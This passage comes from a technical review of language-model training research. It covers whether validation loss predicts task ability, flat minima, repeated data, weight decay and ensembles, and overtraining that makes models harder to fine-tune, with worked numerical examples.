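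This is compatible with Du's results, in which models with equal loss had about equal MMLU scores. MMLU would still count as irregular in Lourie's classification because of its threshold. Loss can therefore be a good way to compare two existing models on a task even when it poorly forecasts how an untrained model will score.

The choice of validation text also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, both groups fell on the same curve of score against loss when the validation text came from C4. When it was computer code, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the validation text from C4 to code reversed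 which training corpus looked better. C4 contains very little code and RedPajama a good deal, so loss on code probably reflects how much code a model was trained on more than its general ability.

The trend for a task can also depend on the experimental setup. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three followed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first study, because the models in the second covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and leave open whether better methods could make forecasts reliable.

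Comparing models by loss seems to be fair mainly when they were trained on the same corpus. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan et al. (2025), who found that loss corresponded to ability across model sizes, training settings, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Successive generations of commercial models are unlikely to share a corpus.

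Lower loss does not always mean better task scores, even when models are trained on the same data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on tasks. The paper therefore recommends running task evaluations during pretraining.

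### Models with equal loss and different results

The most direct way to test whether loss alone predicts ability is to hold loss fixed and change something else. Liu, Xie and colleagues did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial text. They could calculate the text's entropy, which is the lowest possible loss, and so tell when a model had nearly reached it. They could also generate as much fresh text as they needed to prevent overfitting.

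The text came from a random grammar, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. The lowest possible losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats, respectively. The models filled in missing words using the words on both sides, as the older model BERT does, instead of predicting the next token.

Liu and colleagues mostly measured ability with a linear probe. They froze the pretrained model and trained a single linear layer on its internal activations to solve a new task, such as identifying the grammatical category at some position in a sentence. A good probe score means the activations contain the information needed for the task in an easily usable form.

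They made three comparisons:

- **Longer training.** After the loss had stopped improving, accuracy on new tasks kept rising. In two of the runs it gained 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points.
- **Larger models.** Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones had higher probe accuracy. The gains were 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the text from the language model.
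- **Altered training.** Liu and colleagues added a second objective designed to spoil the model for later tasks while leaving its loss alone. It worked, as the table shows for two tasks on the grammar text.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil it | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True word probabilities only | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

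The last row is for an imaginary model whose activations are just the correct probabilities for each hidden word. Its loss is the lowest possible, but the probe did worse with it than with either real model. Normal training must therefore produce something useful in the activations that the loss does not measure.

### Flat and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by the shape of the loss surface. If a model had only two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the height of the ground there would be the model's loss. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point, or minimum. Two minima can be equally low even if one lies in a broad basin and the other in a narrow pit. A small change to the weights barely affects the loss in the basin but raises it a lot in the pit.

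For example, two models with a single weight w might have losses of 3 + 0.5w² and 3 + 50w². Both losses have a minimum of 3 at w = 0. Moving w to 0.1 raises the first loss to 3.005 and the second to 3.5. The second derivative, which measures how sharply a curve bends, is 1 for the first loss and 100 for the second.

A real model has a second derivative for every weight. Their sum is the trace of the Hessian, the Hessian being the table of all second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum. If every weight receives an independent random nudge with a small standard deviation s, the loss rises on average by about

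½ × s² × trace.

On a third grammar task, the normally trained model and the deliberately spoiled model had the same loss. The normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the spoiled model. The trace also fell as training continued after convergence, and it was lower in larger models.

Ordinary training moves towards flat minima because it is noisy. Each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of text. Text remains unpredictable even at the lowest possible loss, so each batch still pushes the weights, and the pushes cancel only on average. Liu and colleagues show that the pushes vary most in the directions where the loss surface curves most. If many settings of the weights share the lowest loss, like points along the floor of a valley, the pushes gradually move the weights to wider parts of the valley. The proof assumes a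 smooth, connected valley floor, weights that start on it and a very small learning rate.

The same explanation applies to model size. A larger model can compute the same function as a smaller one by duplicating the smaller model's weights, so the larger model's flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller model's.

There is much less theory on why flatness should help with new tasks. Liu and colleagues prove that it does in one case, a single-layer model that fills in a missing bracket in strings of matching brackets. One solution counts opening and closing brackets with two artificial neurons. Another uses many random neurons that partly cancel each other out. Both fill in the bracket perfectly, but the counting solution is the flattest, and it also works on a new task, measuring how unbalanced a string is.

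The artificial text that made these experiments possible also limits what they imply. Developers cannot currently train a model on real text until its loss reaches the entropy, and Du and colleagues argue that large models are far from that point. Two models at this minimum loss both predict the exact true probabilities, so they would answer any prompt drawn from that text in the same way. Their differences matter when they are trained further or given unfamiliar text. Liu's results are therefore mainly about models as starting points. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also finds cases where the model with the lower pretraining loss does worse after fine-tuning.

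Later evidence from real text gives only limited support to flatness as a predictor of ability. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared methods that save memory during pretraining by restricting the form of the weights or their updates. Perplexity alone predicted task scores well across 90 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.873 in one test. Adding eight measures of the loss surface and the model's internal structure raised the correlation to 0.913. However, flatter minima did not always come with better scores. Fira had the lowest perplexity and a flat minimum, but CoLA, which had one of the sharpest minima, still scored best in several task categories at two of the model sizes.

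### The components of cross-entropy

Another approach is to look for the part of the loss that measures ability. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* starts from the rank error, which is the number of tokens the model gave a higher probability than the correct one. The rank error is 0 if the correct token was the most probable.

Let p(e) be the share of tokens with rank error e, and let Q(e) be the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token in those cases. Let C be the sum of all the Q(e), and q(e) = Q(e)/C. The cross-entropy is then exactly

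loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) − ln C.

The first term, error-entropy, is the entropy of the rank errors. It is small when nearly all the correct tokens have the same rank, which in a trained model is first place. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often each rank is correct. The third, confidence, lowers the loss when the model gives more probability to correct tokens overall.

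Suppose the correct token is a model's first choice half the time, with a typical probability of 0.6, and its second choice the other half, with a typical probability of 0.2. The error-entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. C is 0.8, so the confidence term adds 0.223, and self-alignment adds 0.144. The total is 1.060 nats, which equals the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.2.

The paper measured the three terms in models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Only error-entropy reliably followed a power law, falling as model size grew. Across all the models, a power law explained 90% of the variation in error-entropy on C4, compared with 87% for the full loss, 22% for self-alignment and 5% for confidence. On Wikipedia and code, it again fit error-entropy only slightly better than the full loss. Error-entropy made up about 90% of the loss in the smallest models, and the paper attributes the slowdown at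 large scales to the decline of that share.

At least part of the slowdown has a simpler explanation. The paper fitted power laws with no constant term for the entropy of the text, which is a floor on the loss. As the loss approaches that floor, it must fall more slowly than a pure power law, whichever component is responsible. The case for error-entropy as the best measure of ability also rests mainly on its definition. It depends on the order in which a model ranks tokens, which common sampling settings do not change. The decomposition is still useful because it shows how the loss can get worse when a model's confidence is badly judged, even as its ranking of tokens improves. This can happen when a model trains on the same text too many times.

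### How many times to repeat the data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how well repeated text substitutes for new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

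They summarised their results in a formula for effective data. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

effective data = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where R\* is about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times U in fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times U. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times U.

Task scores agreed with the loss results. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens in total and tested them on 19 language tasks. Scores did not differ significantly for up to about four passes over the data, but fell with more passes.

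In this formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was wrong for the most extreme runs. In models trained for 44 epochs, for example, validation loss rose partway through training and ended far above the prediction. The researchers expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, could prevent this.

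The formula also applies only to repeating the whole dataset. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) drew 10% of the training tokens from a small pool of repeated documents and the rest from documents outside the pool. It varied only the size of the pool. In a run of 100 billion tokens, for example, the repeated 10 billion could be 1 billion tokens seen ten times or 10 million seen a thousand times. At every model size, validation loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A likely reason is that a large pool with few repeats is almost as good as fresh text, while a model can memorise a tiny pool quickly and with little harm to the rest of its learning.

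### Regularisation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on computing power. With standard settings, both more passes over the data and larger models eventually raised the validation loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each.

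The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual examples. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best here was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew.

Ensembles lowered it further. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same data and averaged their scores for each possible next token. They then fitted curves to estimate the loss each approach would reach with unlimited computing power:

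| Approach, with 200 million tokens | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 |
| Tuned ensemble of very many 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of very many very large models | 3.17 |

They estimate that the standard approach would need about five times as much data to match the result in the last row. The last three rows are extrapolations, but a real ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard approach would achieve with 3.75 times as much data.

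Kim and colleagues also tested whether validation loss predicts ability when data are scarce. They chose their methods by validation loss alone and ran three science and common-sense benchmarks only at the end. Models with a lower loss made fewer errors on average, and the best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by 9%.

Yang and colleagues explain why averaging helps. In their simplified mathematical model, with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the error of an ensemble of E models is

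shared error + (individual error − shared error) / E.

The shared error comes from the data that all the models have in common. When a model is just large enough to fit its data exactly, the shared error stays bounded late in training, and only the error that differs between models keeps growing. Averaging four models removes three quarters of this differing error. In the paper's language model experiments, four models together had a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of compute.

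The number of useful passes also depends on details that developers had chosen for single-pass training. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. With batches of 512 sequences, which is at or below the usual size for such models, validation loss reached its minimum of 3.124 after eight passes. With batches of 64, it reached a minimum of 2.977 after 20 passes. Small batches make training noisier, which probably acts as regularisation. Cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass, together with changes to how the model stores its vocabulary, lowered the minimum to 2.946 and moved it to 32 passes. A smaller model with 153 million parameters kept improving for 240 passes.

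Replacing some input tokens at random can also limit the rise in validation loss. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, validation loss in the larger of two models rose by 2.04 nats over 32 epochs with replacement and 2.73 without it. In the smaller model, it rose by 1.58 nats with replacement and 2.83 without it.

Muennighoff's figure of four passes is still a good guide to how long repeated text stays almost as good as new text. Later work has found that repetition starts to do harm only after many more passes. Training for 32 passes can be useful, but it lowers the loss less than training on 32 times as much text would, because the last few passes help very little.

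### When task scores improve as validation loss rises

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* mainly studies models that fill in masked words, but it also tracks ordinary next-token models trained well past the point of lowest validation loss. The next-token models' task scores often kept improving after that point, in some cases until the end of training.

To explain this, the paper tracked a next-token model with 1 billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. At each checkpoint it measured the loss on the correct and the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. After the model began to overfit, both losses rose, but the loss on wrong answers rose more. The option with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer, so its score depends only on the difference between the losses.

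Validation loss can rise while accuracy improves, because validation loss averages absolute losses, while accuracy depends on whether the correct answer has a lower loss than its rivals. Suppose the loss on a correct answer is 2.0 and the loss on its closest rival is 1.9, so the model picks the rival. After more training, the two losses are 2.6 and 3.2. The model now picks the correct answer, even though it gives that answer a lower probability than before.

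The paper suggests that repetition makes the model overconfident about some pieces of text, which raises the loss sharply wherever the model is wrong. A few such tokens can raise the average loss even if the model predicts the rest of the text better than before. Suppose that on 98 tokens of a 100-token validation text the loss falls by 0.1 nats, but on the other two the model lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.00001, which adds 6.9 nats each. The average loss then rises by 0.04 nats. If the two tokens are a name and a date that have no bearing on any test question, scores can still improve. The paper measured the two losses only for multiple choice. For written answers, it saw the same delay on programming tasks and offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

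This seems to conflict with Kim's results, in which models that had also seen their training data many times scored better when their validation loss was lower. But Kim and colleagues compared models tuned and stopped to minimize validation loss, whereas the diffusion paper followed single runs beyond that point. The loss can therefore be a good way to choose between well-tuned models even if it doesn't reliably show when a particular run has stopped learning anything useful.

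Data quality can also make validation loss and benchmark scores rank models differently. The diffusion paper trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality web text, using 1 billion tokens of each, repeated for 96 passes. Better text gave better benchmark scores, but the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss. The validation set came from C4, a different collection, so its style may have been closest to the medium-quality text.

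These models were weak, so the experiments provide little evidence about difficult reasoning. A next-token model trained on 1 billion repeated tokens reached 41% on HellaSwag and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The improvement also ends eventually. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), the validation loss of a next-token model began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, and its scores on HellaSwag and a test of everyday physical knowledge began to fall after about 30,000.

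## Overtraining: when longer pretraining gives a worse starting point

Most of the scores so far come from models tested right after pretraining, but nearly every model people use has also been post-trained. Longer pretraining normally gives a model a lower loss and better scores. But in some experiments, a later checkpoint does worse than an earlier one from the same run after both get the same fine-tuning.

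### Overtraining on purpose

Developers usually overtrain deliberately. The Chinchilla study estimated that a given amount of computing power gives the lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 1 billion parameters, so its compute-optimal amount of training data is about 20 billion tokens. Its developers used about 3 trillion, or 150 times as many.

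Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. With the same compute, the developers could have trained a model with about 12 billion parameters on 245 billion tokens. That model would have had a lower loss, but generating each token would have taken about 12 times as much compute. If many people will use a model, the compute saved by making it smaller can outweigh the extra compute needed to train it. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

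*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "catastrophic overtraining" for pretraining past the point where more tokens make the model worse after a later change, such as fine-tuning. A model can be trained on far more than the compute-optimal number of tokens without reaching that point.

### The drop in OLMo-1B

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, taken after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. One of their datasets was Anthropic-HH, which has about 180,000 instructions with responses. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights) and kept the rate whose model scored best on AlpacaEval, a test in which a stronger model compares answers to instructions with those of a reference model.

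Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but once fine-tuned, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

The result depends on the fine-tuning data and the test. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image questions kept improving with longer pretraining, but scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, got worse. Model size also matters. Using the same methods, they found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

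The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had trained at lower learning rates as well as on more tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments of their own.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

The researchers pretrained separate models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run. The longest run for the 30-million-parameter model used about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

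In their simplest test, Springer and colleagues added random noise to every weight and measured how much the perplexity on held-out web text rose. They scaled the noise to the size of each layer's initial weights, so that every model received the same amount. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same noise damaged it, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

Progressive sensitivity leads to catastrophic overtraining when the damage grows faster than the model improves. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.2 after a short pretraining run and 3.1 after a long one. If the noise adds 0.1 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the losses become 3.3 and 3.4, so the model from the longer run is now worse. In the experiments, perplexity after the noise first fell with more pretraining and then rose. With more noise, it began to rise after fewer tokens.

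Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though not at random. At a given learning rate, it moved the weights about the same distance regardless of how long the model had been pretrained, but web-text perplexity increased more in models that had been pretrained longer.

Quantization also changes a model's weights, rounding each one to a nearby value that takes fewer bits to store, which saves memory. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. In the 60-million-parameter models, rounding to 4 bits did much more damage after long pretraining than after short pretraining. This group shares several members with Springer's, so the result is not a fully independent check.

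### A simplified model of the damage

Springer and colleagues also studied a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies its input by two d × d weight matrices. Its pretraining task consists of separate features with different strengths, and the network learns the strongest first. A feature of strength σ adds σ² to the loss until the network learns it.

Once the network has learned a feature, noise can damage it. The feature is a product of weights in the two matrices, so noise in one matrix gets multiplied by the weights in the other. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ changes the expected noisy loss by

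2dγ²σ − σ².

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the gain from learning the feature. Learning a feature helps only if its strength σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 adds 1 to the loss through noise but removes 4. Learning a feature of strength 0.4 adds 0.2 and removes only 0.16. Since the model learns weak features last, further pretraining eventually does more harm than good.

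Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength σ to the strength τ that the new task needs. A feature the network has not learned stays at zero. After complete fine-tuning, a learned feature adds (τ − σ)² to the loss on the original task, and an unlearned one adds σ². If σ is 1 and τ is 3, the learned feature adds 4 and the unlearned one adds 1, so the network would do better on the original task if it had never learned the feature. Springer and colleagues prove that such harm is inevitable if the features learned later differ enough between the two tasks and nothing restrains the fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the harm but makes the network fit the new task worse.

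This model explains why a network forgets more of its original task. It does not explain the lower AlpacaEval scores, because in the model a network that has learned more features can always fit the new task better.

### The learning rate in fine-tuning

If later checkpoints are more sensitive, a developer can fine-tune them with a lower learning rate, but this works only if the lower rate still teaches the task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, using the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task. With very long pretraining, web-text perplexity still got worse on four of the six datasets, and performance on the fine-tuning task got worse on two.

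They explain the differences by how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, both measures can keep improving. If it falls slowly, the model may improve at the new task while forgetting more of everything else. If it stays the same, both measures eventually get worse. Choosing a rate below the best one reduces forgetting but makes the model somewhat worse at the new task.

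Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. In a single update, the change in a model's internal activations grew in proportion to the learning rate, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. For example, if doubling the rate doubles the change in activations but reduces the loss only 1.5 times as much, reaching a given loss takes a third more change. The comparison used training loss, so it does not show which rate gives the best results on new instructions.

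Another remedy is to start fine-tuning gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints with the loss

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. This reduced the harm from overtraining, so the drop depends partly on how the developer fine-tunes the checkpoint.

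### The learning rate in pretraining

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. It may also make the model more sensitive to later changes in its weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. An update with learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w, which is closer to the minimum only if h is less than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where h is below 20. At 0.01, it can settle where h is close to 200, and a small change to the weight there raises the loss about ten times as much as the same change would where h is 20. Language models are trained with more complicated updates, so this limit may not apply to them exactly.

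Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on published checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3-3B. They conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, causes overtraining, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

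Springer's small models complicate this conclusion, because those trained on more tokens were more sensitive even though all their learning rates ended at zero. But a longer run also spends more updates at low learning rates, so these experiments do not separate that effect from the effect of more tokens.

Experiments that directly change the schedule support a role for the learning rate. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models, lowering the learning rate over a different share of the run for each. Lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting.

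Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models without lowering the learning rate. They compared this with several standard schedules and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each model. With 8 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a pretraining loss 0.127 nats higher than the best standard schedule, but after fine-tuning, its average score on three tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness was 1.1 points higher. With 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 nats higher and the final score only 0.3 points higher. The constant rate also gave better results after fine-tuning when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens.

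A developer can also train a model directly to be less sensitive to changes in its weights. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which estimates each update from nearby weights where the loss is higher, and so favours weights that tolerate small changes. They used it for the last 50 billion tokens of training on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 43.2 with the ordinary method. Its benchmark score fell 31% less than the ordinary model's after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after 4-bit quantization. The method gave no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data.

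### Weight decay

Stronger weight decay can also raise pretraining loss but produce a better fine-tuned model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* pretrained models that differed only in weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table compares the value that gave the lowest validation loss with the one that gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for validation loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
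|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the overtrained model, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave validation losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. The model trained with 0.1 had the lowest loss but did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than either of the others. Perplexity was about 10% higher at 1.0 than at 0.1, which most developers would consider a clear failure if they looked only at pretraining.

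The paper offers three possible explanations. With more weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations. Some of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other, became simpler. The gap between training loss and validation loss also shrank, so the model had memorised less. The experiments show that these changes accompany better fine-tuning, but not which of them causes it.

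Validation loss was still a useful guide, because models with a lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. It failed mainly when models had fairly similar losses. According to the paper, in very large or heavily overtrained models, a lower loss may help more than easier fine-tuning.

### Two checkpoints of OLMo 3

The studies so far describe sensitivity that builds up over pretraining, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found abilities that repeatedly disappeared and came back. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 models on questions where a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt listed subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion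 and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks showed no such swings.

Wen and colleagues then compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done consistently well on these tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which had done badly. After both were fine-tuned on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After a more general fine-tuning, they also tested resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final checkpoint of the run.

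This is good evidence that a developer who always takes the last checkpoint can miss the best starting point, but weak evidence that more pretraining is generally harmful, because the researchers picked the two checkpoints for their contrasting results. The later one was trained on only 9% more tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest that the most recent training data determines whether a model relies on general methods or superficial patterns. In a small follow-up, they kept training one checkpoint on data selected to favour general methods, and its score on the test with sequential answers became more stable.

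### Experiments in which more pretraining kept helping

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found no such harm. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of chess reasoning, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. At every model size, more pretraining gave better puzzle scores, and models that were better before fine-tuning stayed better after it. For a fixed pretraining budget, the best balance between model size and number of training tokens was nearly the same whether they judged it by validation loss or by puzzle scores.

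Validation loss also predicted the scores after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. Models trained on more tokens improved faster during reinforcement learning.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and a corpus of mostly mathematical text. They compared 14 checkpoints trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results on mathematics after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

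The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| Models | Most tokens per parameter | Tested on | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | About 3,000 | Instructions and general benchmarks | Worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |
| Small models, 30 million parameters | About 4,300 | Web text and the fine-tuning task | Web text worse on four of six datasets, the task worse on two |
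| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | About 150 | Science questions after maths training | Worse in one selected pair |
| Maths model, 1 billion parameters | 200 | Mathematics after maths training | Better throughout |

The most important difference is probably what the researchers tested. Shen and colleagues pretrained, fine-tuned and tested each model in the same subject, so they would not have noticed if it had got worse at other subjects. Springer's theory also predicts the least harm when pretraining and fine-tuning need similar features. Wen's results fit this explanation because later checkpoints of OLMo 3 did better on the kind of task they were fine-tuned for, but did not generalise better to other reasoning.

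The maths model also had less pretraining for its size, stopping at 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500. Some of the smallest chess models may have come much closer to 2,500, so the amount of pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues also gave every maths checkpoint its own short period of falling learning rate before fine-tuning, which removed a difference that remained between the OLMo-1B checkpoints.

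Wen's and Shen's results are compatible in any case, because performance can improve over a twentyfold increase in tokens and still be worse at some checkpoint than at a slightly earlier one.

### Replications and larger models

Other groups have reproduced the growth in forgetting more consistently than the drop in instruction following. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also fine-tuned successive checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. Loss on held-out Anthropic-HH text kept falling with longer pretraining, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. But the late checkpoints were about equal as chat models, each winning nearly 50% of comparisons with the final one.

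*EvoLM* (2025) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 320 billion tokens. As pretraining grew longer, its benefit to the fine-tuned models shrank and may have turned into a slight loss. Reinforcement learning did not remove this limit. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that after longer pretraining, a small disturbance changed the outcome of fine-tuning more easily for language models but less easily for small image models.

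Springer's 7-billion-parameter model showed no drop, but it may not have been trained for long enough to show one. Its 3 trillion training tokens came to about 430 per parameter. It would have needed about 17.5 trillion to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline, though the threshold may not depend on this ratio alone. Developers already train models of this size on nearly that much text, as they did with Llama 3 8B.

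Some of the causes also appear in larger models. Apertus 8B became more sensitive as its learning rate fell, and the constant learning rate in Yano's experiments helped more at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. But those experiments compared learning rates, not lengths of pretraining. Apart from Wen's selected pair, all the clear cases of more tokens leading to a worse fine-tuned model come from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

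## Fine-tuning past the lowest validation loss: cases where answers improve

The usual advice for fine-tuning is to stop when validation loss starts to rise. OpenAI kept training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, past that point and got better answers. Other researchers have gone much further, training models on a tiny dataset until the training loss was almost zero, and people preferred the resulting models' writing.

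### How the mean can rise while answers improve

Suppose a model answers five questions, each with two possible answers. The table shows the probability it assigns to the right answer at an earlier and a later checkpoint.

| Question | Probability, earlier | Loss, earlier | Probability, later | Loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
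| 3 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.799 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.0005 | 7.601 |
| **Mean loss** | | 0.694 | | 1.558 |
| **Median loss** | | 0.598 | | 0.051 |
| **Accuracy** | | 3 of 5 | | 4 of 5 |

The mean loss more than doubles, although the model now gets one more question right. The whole increase comes from question 5, which the model was already getting wrong. The median loss, which doesn't depend on how large the biggest losses are, falls by more than 90%.

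For the same reason, the median can stay the same when accuracy changes. If the later checkpoint had given the right answer to question 4 a probability of 0.0005 as well, the median would still be 0.051, but accuracy would be back to three out of five.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

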